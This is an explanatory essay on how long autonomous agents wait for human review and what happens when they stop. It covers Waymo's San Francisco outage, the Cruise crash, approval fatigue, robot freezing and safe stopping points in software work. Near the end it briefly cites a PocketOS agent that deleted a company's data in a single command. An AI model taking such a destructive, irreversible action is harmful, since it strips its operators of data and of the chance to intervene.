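The queue grows long even though the reviewer could, on average, keep up with 28 requests an hour, because the reviewer can't save up idle minutes and so has little spare time to clear the backlog after a busy spell. If every review took exactly two minutes, the average time at 28 requests an hour would fall to 16 minutes, but the queue would still grow without limit if 31 requests arrived every hour.

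An agent that considers only its own delay will ask too often. At 28 requests an hour, one extra request waits about 30 minutes for its own answer but adds about 7 hours to the combined waits of the others. At 20 requests an hour, it adds 12 minutes to their combined waits. Designers should therefore count the whole increase in waiting, including the delay to other requests, when they set the threshold for asking.

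Reviewers answer faster when they share a queue. If two reviewers each get 28 requests an hour and a request takes 30 minutes on average, including the wait, a single queue reduces the average to about 16 minutes because neither reviewer is idle while the other has a backlog.

All these figures assume that the agents' doubts arise independently. Suppose 100 agents each ask a question once every five hours, which makes 20 requests an hour, and they wait an average of 6 minutes for an answer, including time in the queue. Then a file format changes and all 100 ask about it at once. At 2 minutes per request, the reviewer needs 3 hours and 20 minutes to answer them. If ordinary requests keep arriving at 20 an hour, the backlog shrinks by only 10 an hour and takes 10 hours to clear.

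A shared cause of doubt is the worst case for a reviewer, because many agents ask for help at once and staffing based on average demand can't keep up. It also tends to arise when something has gone wrong, so some of the waiting requests may be urgent. But if all 100 agents are asking the same question, one answer could settle it for all of them.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. A car could also ask a person at one of the company's support centres to confirm that it was safe to cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

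Waymo (2026) said in a filing to California's utilities regulator that the first traffic signals went dark at about noon, and that its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests to the remote agents rose far above their usual level, and the agents took longer to reply. Some cars stood at dark intersections waiting for an answer and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m.

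Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a stop in which a car can't proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself. Waymo points out that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, so the total doesn't measure how often a car was stuck waiting for confirmation. The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day.

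The same event also overloaded Waymo's hotline for first responders. City emergency dispatchers called it 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on the phone, most of it on hold by the city's estimate. One call lasted 53 minutes. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives these figures and describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late because a stopped Waymo was in its way. At 5:28 p.m. staff first asked for someone to move the car, and at 5:55 they were still asking when a team would come.

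Suspending rides didn't end the trouble, because the cars were already on the streets. The city received most reports between 6 and 8 p.m. It counted 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday. It acknowledges that its records can't cleanly separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software didn't seem to have failed. He called the problem an "operational management failure". The cars worked as designed, but the design depended on a quick answer.

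In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, who studies the law of automated driving, speculates that a company's poor sorting and assignment of requests could cause longer delays than a shortage of staff alone. He also noticed that some of the cars were blocking one another. If a remote agent answers the second car in a line first, that car still can't move, so the order of the answers matters as well as their number.

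Waymo has since added an internal alert for surges in requests about dark signals, and staff can now mark a whole region as having no power. Cars there no longer need to ask about dark signals, according to Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. The company also told city supervisors that it had created a triage system for operational problems. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, adds that Waymo wouldn't tell the supervisors how long its cars had blocked traffic or how many remote agents it has per car.

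Marking a region is a good way to resolve a doubt shared across the fleet, because a person answers the question only once. But it also removes a check by remote agents. Whether that is safe depends on how often those agents used to stop a car from making a mistake at a dark signal, and Waymo's accounts of the outage don't include that number.

### Fast connections and wrong answers

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43 cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the typical one-way signal delay as 150 milliseconds to centres in the United States and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey, Waymo said that requests are answered in seconds on average, including the time the agent takes to respond, and that the car resolves the vast majority of requests itself before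 anyone replies.

Senator Edward J. Markey questioned seven autonomous vehicle companies about their remote staff. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, gives average one-way delays from about 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and a worst case of 500 milliseconds at May Mobility. No federal standard limits these delays. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles send requests for help.

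That missing number matters more for these services than the network delay. Most remote agents only give advice, and a car that has stopped to ask for it can usually wait half a second. Half a second is a long time for a person who is steering a car remotely, and research cited in the senator's report suggests that even 300 milliseconds can be dangerous. The harmful delays in San Francisco lasted minutes and came from the queue. Outsiders can't estimate how close a company's queue is to overload without knowing how many requests arrive.

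A quick answer can also be wrong. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a query to remote assistance about whether this was a school bus with active signals. A worker in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. There was no crash. These details come from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal accident investigator that had not yet determined a cause.

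All seven companies had told Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Markey's report points out that the Austin case casts doubt on that. The car had already done the right thing by stopping, and asking made the outcome worse.

A car can guard against this by treating an answer as evidence instead of an order. Suppose a car is 90% sure that a bus has active signals, and that remote agents answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. If an agent answers "No", the odds that the signals are active fall from 9:1 to 9:19, a probability of 32%. The car should stay where it is, since the bus will soon leave and passing it could kill a child. If a second agent independently answered "No", the probability would fall to about 2%. But two people looking at the same unclear picture may make the same mistake, so the second answer usually lowers the probability by less than this.

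A second federal agency is investigating cases like the one in Austin. In November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration began examining whether a Waymo software fix had failed, because most of the reported incidents in which Waymo cars passed school buses happened after the company said it had finished installing the fix. The Austin case also came after the fix. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) puts the number of cars involved at 2,895. The agency has not yet determined what caused the incidents, so it isn't clear how many involved wrong advice from a remote agent.

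### Reviewers who approve too easily

People who approve many requests may stop reading them, especially if nearly all of them are fine. This is often called *approval fatigue*. It also shortens waiting times, so the queue looks like it is working better. Suppose a careful two-minute review catches 90% of wrong plans and a 30-second skim catches 40%. At 28 requests an hour, a reviewer who switches from careful reviews to skimming cuts the average time to an answer from 30 minutes to about 40 seconds. If one request in 20 is wrong, the reviewer also misses six times as many wrong plans, 0.84 an hour instead of 0.14.

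A company that tracked only response times would see a great improvement. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes also looking at how people approve. Under its draft scheme, a bank couldn't claim that a person approves every important action just because its software has an approval step. The logs would also have to show that reviewers take time to decide and sometimes edit or reject proposals. If the logs showed reflexive approval, the scheme would classify the agent as more autonomous than the bank intended.

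These signs are ambiguous by themselves. A low rejection rate may mean that the reviewer isn't paying attention or that the agent rarely makes mistakes. Hsu and colleagues therefore also suggest planting incorrect proposals among the real ones to see whether the reviewer catches them, and using software to intercept any that the reviewer approves.

Such a test needs many planted errors to be informative. If a reviewer catches 12 out of 20, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 78%. The test also adds to the queue. At 28 requests an hour, one planted error an hour would raise the average time to an answer from 30 minutes to an hour. A manager should add staff first or plant errors when the queue is short, although a reviewer may also be more careful then.

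Hsu and colleagues propose their scheme but don't test whether it improves people's reviews. They base their concern on older automation research, which found that people supervising a competent machine tend to become slow, disengaged and too ready to approve.

Another possible remedy is to make reviewers wait. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos ran an experiment with 199 people who made decisions about food with advice from a simulated AI. To make people think before accepting the advice, they tried making them wait for it, showing it only on request, and having them decide before seeing it. People followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when they immediately saw the advice and an explanation, but they disliked the designs that worked best. The main comparison pooled the results from all three designs, so it doesn't show how much a delay achieves by itself.

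In that experiment the delay came before people saw the advice, so they had time to form their own opinion. A delay after a reviewer has seen an agent's proposal may be less useful, since the reviewer can just wait for the button to become active. The experiments on doctors give this doubt some support, because doctors who took longer over the same written case were no more accurate. A reviewer who has to write down which volume should be deleted before seeing the agent's choice would at least spend the time on the decision.

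A forced delay also reduces how many requests a reviewer can handle. If it adds a minute to each two-minute review, and the reviewer does nothing else in that minute, capacity falls from 30 requests an hour to 20. If 20 requests arrive each hour, the average time from arrival to decision is 6 minutes without the delay, but with it the queue grows without limit. Pressure to clear that queue could make the reviewer less careful and cancel the benefit of the delay, so a designer should reserve forced delays for the few irreversible actions.

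### How quickly people step in, and how long agents can wait

There is little direct evidence on how quickly people notice an agent's mistake. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people as they each did 20 tasks on websites with an agent. On ten standard tasks, such as finding a flight within a budget, the agent worked for an average of 93 seconds and the person for 24. On tasks that the participants chose themselves, the averages were 72 and 14 seconds. These figures measure how long people spent acting, not how soon they noticed a problem.

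People also differed in how they supervised. Some rarely intervened, while others stepped in often and passed control back and forth with the agent. One group usually took over late in the task and finished it themselves. An agent can't safely assume that silence means approval, because a user who rarely intervenes may not be watching.

Guo and colleagues trained models to predict when a person would step in, so that an agent could stop and ask beforehand. The models were over 60% better at this than the same models without the training, and people rated agents that used them 37% more useful. Such predictions could reduce oversight latency to almost nothing for mistakes the user would have caught, but they don't help with mistakes the user wouldn't have noticed, since the models learn from what people did.

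Many agents in use have time to wait a few minutes. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people who build agents that companies had deployed or were piloting in 2025. Of those who answered a question about speed, 66% could accept response times of minutes or longer, and 17% had set no limit. In a separate set of 20 case studies, 15 agents could work in the background (for example, preparing requests for insurance approval), and 5 had to respond in real time (for example, talking to people on the phone). The survey covered how long users can wait for an agent, not how long an agent can wait for a reviewer. Still, an agent has time to ask a question if its user doesn't expect a result until the next day.

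Pan and colleagues also found that 68% of the deployed agents carried out at most ten steps before a person intervened. Suppose an agent with this limit has a task of 100 steps, works for 10 minutes in total, and waits for a person after every ten steps. By Ferrell's formula, the task takes 70 minutes if each answer takes 6 minutes, and more than 5 hours if each takes 30. Checking every 25 steps instead cuts those times to 34 minutes and a little over 2 hours, but a mistake can then affect 25 steps before anyone sees it. Agents have become much more capable since the survey, so a ten-step limit may now be less common.

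### Ways to shorten or use the wait

An agent with three questions can send them together and wait once instead of three times. If each answer takes 6 minutes, this saves about 12 minutes, less the extra time the reviewer spends reading a longer message. It works only if the agent knows all three questions at the start, and many gaps in a request become visible only after work has begun. When many agents have the same question, software can combine their requests and send them all one answer. But if the remote agents answering questions are wrong 2% of the time, 100 separate answers will include about two mistakes, while a single shared answer has a 2% chance of misleading all 100 agents. A shared answer should therefore be reviewed more carefully, which the company has time for because it replaces 99 other answers.

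*Answering urgent requests first.* At 28 requests an hour, suppose 4 are urgent and the reviewer always takes those next. Urgent requests then get an answer in about 4 minutes on average instead of 30, and the rest take only about 34. However, someone has to decide what counts as urgent. If agents label their own requests and most of them choose "urgent", the advantage disappears. It is harder to exaggerate urgency when the label depends on what the agent is doing, for example if a car blocking a road always goes first.

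*Continuing with reversible work.* A coding agent that has asked whether it may delete a volume can write tests while it waits. Suppose the answer takes 30 minutes and has a 20% chance of making the tests useless. The agent saves 24 minutes on average, and discarding the tests does no harm. It saves less if each new piece of work depends on the answer, because a "No" then undoes all of it and the reviewer has more to read. An agent should prefer work that it will need whatever the answer is. A car stopped in the middle of an intersection can't do this, because it blocks the road while it waits.

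An agent can stop waiting after a fixed time and take a default action. That action should lead to a *fallback state*, where the agent can stop without creating new danger. An agent that plans to delete a volume can usually just leave it alone, but a truck on a freeway has to do more. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, writes that if nobody answers one of the company's driverless trucks, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. The Waymo cars that kept waiting at dark intersections were not in a fallback state, because stopping there was itself a problem.

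A time limit that affects few requests on a normal day can decide most of them on a busy one. With a 15-minute limit and 20 requests an hour, about 8% of requests expire. At 28 an hour, up to 61% do, although the share will be lower if expired requests leave the queue and shorten it. The agents get less work done that day if the default is to leave the data alone, but if the default is to go ahead, most of their requests are approved because nobody had time to read them.

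## When stopping does harm

Stopping has its own effects, as it did for the Waymo cars at San Francisco's dark intersections, and they depend on where the agent is and what is happening around it. The basic rule for waiting assigns doing nothing a value of 0. If stopping is worth −2 instead, the agent does better to carry out a plan worth −1 on average, which the basic rule would reject.

### The freezing robot problem

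Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the Robot*, studied robots that move through crowds. Once a crowd is complicated enough, the robot's planning program rates every path forward as unsafe, and the robot halts or makes unnecessary manoeuvres. This is called the *freezing robot problem*.

Growing uncertainty can cause it. Suppose a robot 50 cm wide is heading toward a row of people who are also 50 cm wide, with gaps of 1.5 m between them. The robot's uncertainty about each person's sideways position has a standard deviation that grows by 20 cm for every second it looks ahead, and it tries to stay two standard deviations away from everyone. The part of a gap that looks safe t seconds ahead is then

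1.5 − 0.8t metres.

Beyond 1.25 seconds this is narrower than the robot, so no path looks safe, although the real gaps are three times the robot's width.

Better predictions would solve this case, but not a denser one. If the gaps are only 30 cm wide, a robot that knows exactly where everyone is heading still finds no way through. It would have 60 cm if the people on either side of a gap each moved 15 cm aside. Trautman and Krause conclude that uncertainty has little to do with freezing. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) counts overcautious predictions as one cause, but agrees that even perfect predictions don't help a robot that expects no cooperation.

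Trautman and Krause's remedy is to predict the robot's path and everyone else's together, with a method called interacting Gaussian processes. It starts with a probability for each path on its own, then adjusts for the others:

probability of a set of paths ∝ product of the separate probabilities × a factor near 0 if any two paths come too close.

The robot follows its own part of the most probable set.

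Suppose a robot and a person meet head-on, and each would go straight 80% of the time and step aside 20% of the time if the other weren't there. The last factor rules out the case where both go straight, which accounts for 64% of the probability. The person steps aside in 20 of the remaining 36 percentage points, so the chance that the person steps aside rises from 20% to 56%.

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested an extended version in 488 runs among real people. At about one person per square metre, it did roughly as well as a human operator steering the robot remotely. A planner that didn't model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. The method assumes that people will avoid a collision, but someone looking at a phone may not step aside, so the robot still has to watch and be able to stop.

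Freezing remains a problem for robots in crowds in 2026. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) reduced it in *HiCrowd* by having the robot follow groups of people already going its way. They tested this on recorded crowds and on simulated crowds that reacted to the robot.

It is hard to tell how close such methods are to a solution, because many tests are easier than a real crowd in one respect and harder in another. The simulator in *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026) puts 20 people in a 12 m by 12 m square, or one person per 7 square metres. That is about a seventh of the density at which Trautman and colleagues' robot matched a human operator. The simulated people also ignore the robot, so it can't succeed by pushing its way through, but it doesn't get the cooperation that a robot needs in a dense crowd either. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) says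 that many demonstrations don't test crowds denser than those used in development.

### Where a driverless car can stop

When a driverless car can't continue normally, it performs a *minimal risk manoeuvre* to reach a *minimal risk condition*, which the European Union defines as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The car may still stop somewhere dangerous.

The best place for a vehicle to stop depends on the road and the fault. According to BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, a car with a minor sensor fault might pull off a highway onto the hard shoulder, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged front sensor might halt immediately.

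Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, compare what can go wrong with each choice.

| Response | Main dangers |
|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | Faster traffic may hit the car, and the car blocks the road |
| Pull onto the shoulder | The car has to move despite its fault, and may later have to rejoin fast traffic |
| Continue slowly to an exit | The car may swerve, or lose its connection to a remote operator and stop somewhere worse |

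Stopping in the road is much more dangerous when traffic is fast. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 35 metres to stop from 50 km/h, but about 129 metres from 120 km/h. A car that stops just round a bend may therefore only hold up traffic in a city, but on a motorway it could cause a fatal crash.

Kröger and Brettin's comparison is based on expert judgement, including two brainstorming sessions with at most eight people, and they didn't measure the risks. Their main proposal is still sensible. If a minimal risk manoeuvre would leave a car in unacceptable danger, the car probably shouldn't drive on that road, even if it can handle the road when everything works.

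Stopping can also protect the car while harming other people. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of such cases. In Austin in 2024, several driverless cars pulled over in severe weather and partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. In 2026, a car reportedly stopped in the road near the scene of a fatal shooting and obstructed an emergency medical vehicle. These cases show that designers have to consider harm to people outside the car. They aren't a reason to abandon stopping as a fallback, because a list of failures can't show how often they happen or how many crashes the same behaviour prevented.

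### The Cruise collision

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car owned by General Motors' subsidiary Cruise. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what happened next from an investigation Cruise commissioned.

| Seconds from the car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.78 | The pedestrian enters the car's lane. Braking now would avoid her, but the car doesn't brake |
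| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph and wrongly registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect while the car is still moving |
| 5.8 | The car responds to a slipping wheel and begins to slow down |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. If it hadn't detected the slipping wheel, it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

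Pulling over is a reasonable default after a minor side impact because it clears the road. Here it did serious harm because the car was wrong about what it had hit and where she was. Its first stop lasted about a twentieth of a second, too short for anyone to correct the mistake. Koopman argues that waiting briefly for remote staff would have been justified even if the car blocked traffic. The staff could see and hear the collision within seconds, so the wait could have been short.

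Koopman suggests that earlier criticism of Cruise cars for blocking streets may have encouraged the company to make them move quickly. If so, an attempt to fix one harmful default helped produce another. Krisher (2023) reports that Cruise later recalled all 950 of its cars and that its new software keeps a car stationary in similar cases. Staying still is a better default when a person may be under the car, but it would be wrong on a railway crossing with a train approaching.

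The car had also relied too heavily on a prediction before the collision. It kept accelerating while the pedestrian was crossing its lane because it predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. She did leave the lane, but then the Nissan knocked her back into it. The same kind of prediction can fail for a robot that relies on people in a crowd to make room for it.

### What the rules require

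Under the European Union's 2022 regulation, a driverless car involved in an accident must aim to stop and then carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre. It can't resume normal operation until its own checks or a human operator confirm that it is safe, but it doesn't need that confirmation before the manoeuvre. This clause alone might not have prevented the dragging in San Francisco, because the Cruise car stopped and then began such a manoeuvre.

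The regulation also lets an operator ask a stopped car to move to a better place nearby at no more than 6 km/h. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) has a simpler rule for automated parking, requiring a car that recognises damage or misuse to go directly to the minimal risk condition. An immediate stop makes more sense there because these cars drive at no more than 30 km/h in parking areas.

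In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* explains that the rules cover when a car must reach a "mitigated risk condition", but not how it gets there or where it ends up. The car might stop in its lane, on the shoulder or in a parking space. In April, SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal from an engineering standards body, noted that the text required no report when a car reached this condition in an unsafe place. Without such reports, regulators would have trouble finding out which of these stops cause harm.

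California's new rules let its regulator act on that kind of evidence. The regulator can restrict a company's fleet by location, speed or weather, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. It could keep cars off roads where they have nowhere safe to stop.

### When people see a pause coming

Stock exchanges also use automatic pauses, called *circuit breakers*, which halt trading when prices move too far so that investors have time to think. China introduced one for its whole stock market in January 2016. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if the main index moved 5% from the previous day's close, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%.

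*Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues, gives the times of the halts. On January 4, the first trading day under the new rule, the index reached the 5% limit at 1:12 p.m. and the 7% limit at 1:33, less than seven minutes after trading resumed. On January 7 it reached the limits at 9:42 and 9:58 a.m., so investors had only about a minute to trade between the two halts. The regulator suspended the rule from the next day. According to Fortune (2016), its spokesman said the circuit breaker wasn't the main cause of the slump but had done more harm than good.

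One explanation is the *magnet effect*, which Subrahmanyam proposed in 1994. Suppose an investor plans to sell 500 shares now and 500 in an hour. If a trading halt looks likely within the hour, the investor has a reason to sell all 1,000 now. When many investors do this, the price falls faster and the halt becomes more likely.

The evidence for this is mixed but fairly strong for China. Jian and colleagues used second-by-second prices of stock index futures, contracts tied to the value of an index. As the index approached a limit, sudden price jumps became more likely, and traders' demand for immediate sales or purchases rose without a matching rise in supply. Distance to the limit had no such effect on jumps in a comparison period without circuit breakers. But the circuit-breaker rule lasted only four trading days, and the researchers found no increase in the chance of a further price fall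 or in ordinary volatility.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) found that volatility rises sharply near a halt, both in a mathematical model and in market data. Jian and colleagues' results may differ partly because they removed price jumps from their measure of volatility. They also cite studies of other markets that found no magnet effect.

A pause that people expect can bring forward the behaviour it is supposed to calm. For example, if a company's refund agent stops for the day after paying out $50,000, customers who know about the limit have a reason to rush in their claims as the total approaches it. Changing the trigger might help. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* finds in a model that trading halts have smaller side effects when they are triggered by volatility instead of a price level.

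This problem arises only when other people or agents can predict the pause and gain by acting first. A coding agent that pauses while working on its own test files doesn't face it.

### Half-finished software work

Stopping a software agent can also do harm by leaving a task half done. Suppose an agent is moving $500 between accounts at two banks. It withdraws the money from the first account, then becomes unsure of the second account's number and stops. The $500 is now in neither account. If the agent later restarts the transfer, it may withdraw the money twice. It would have been better to check the number before the withdrawal.

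Within a single database, engineers can avoid this with a *transaction*, a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. But an agent shouldn't pause for long during a transaction, because an open transaction can lock records that other people need. If a shop receives 20 orders a second and each needs a locked record, a 30-minute wait for a person to answer holds up 36,000 orders.

A database migration, which changes how a database stores its records, can be too large for one transaction. Suppose an agent has to split 10 million customers' full names into first names and surnames. If it overwrites the records one by one and stops at 40%, neither the old nor the new version of the shop's software can read all of them. A safer method has four stages:

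1. Add empty columns for the first name and surname, and leave the full name in place.
2. Have the software write any new or changed name in both formats, while it continues to read the old one.
3. Copy the existing names in batches, checking each batch.
4. Switch the software to the new columns and delete the old one only after everything has worked for a while.

The agent can now stop after any batch and the shop keeps running. The work takes longer and uses more storage, but the only irreversible step comes last.

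An agent that starts to doubt its work between two safe points has options besides halting immediately. Suppose the shop's website is down during part of a migration, and the shop loses $100 for each minute of downtime. The agent can wait where it is, spend 8 minutes undoing its changes, or spend 2 minutes reaching the next safe point. If its plan is wrong, continuing to the next safe point will also do $10,000 of damage, which waiting for a person's answer would have prevented.

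| Option | 5% chance the plan is wrong, answer in 30 minutes | 20% chance, answer in 30 minutes | 5% chance, answer in 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait on the spot | $3,000 | $3,000 | **$500** |
| Undo, then wait | $800 | **$800** | $800 |
| Continue to the next safe point, then wait | **$700** | $2,200 | $700 |

The best option in each case is in bold. More doubt about the plan favours undoing the work over finishing the stage, and a faster answer favours waiting on the spot. These figures assume that undoing the changes works, which the agent should test on a copy before it takes the website down.

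### Choosing stopping points before starting

In each of these cases the agent would have lost much less by pausing a little earlier. An agent should therefore know its fallback state before it begins, and pause at points where stopping is safe. In practice it can do the following:

- Find the points in the task where everything would keep working if nobody touched it again.
- Do its checks and ask its questions at the last such point before a risky stretch.
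- Work out in advance how to finish or undo each stretch if something goes wrong.
- Before moving to a fallback state, check that it is still safe to do so.

The Cruise car needed the last of these checks. A fallback state can also stop being safe after the agent reaches it. Kröger and Brettin point out that traffic may change around a car on the shoulder, so someone should move it as soon as possible. A half-copied database can also become unsafe if staff edit the old or new column by hand and the two no longer match.

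The time between safe stopping points also matters. An agent that can stop safely every minute can start with some doubts and deal with problems as they appear, but if the next safe point is an hour away, it needs to settle more of those doubts before it starts. Similarly, aviation rules limit how far a twin-engine airliner may fly from a usable airport.

Some tasks have no safe stopping point once they begin. A robot can't pause halfway through a jump, and the PocketOS agent couldn't pause inside the single command that deleted the company's data. In these cases the agent has to do all its checking beforehand, and it usually shouldn't start if too much doubt remains.

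Not starting can also be harmful. If attackers are already copying a hospital's records, an agent that waits for certainty before disconnecting the server lets them continue, but disconnecting it may cut doctors off from information they need. Kröger and Brettin describe the same dilemma for a remote operator who must either leave a car in a dangerous place or move it at an unacceptable risk. In such cases, the agent has no safe default and has to choose the option it expects to do less harm.
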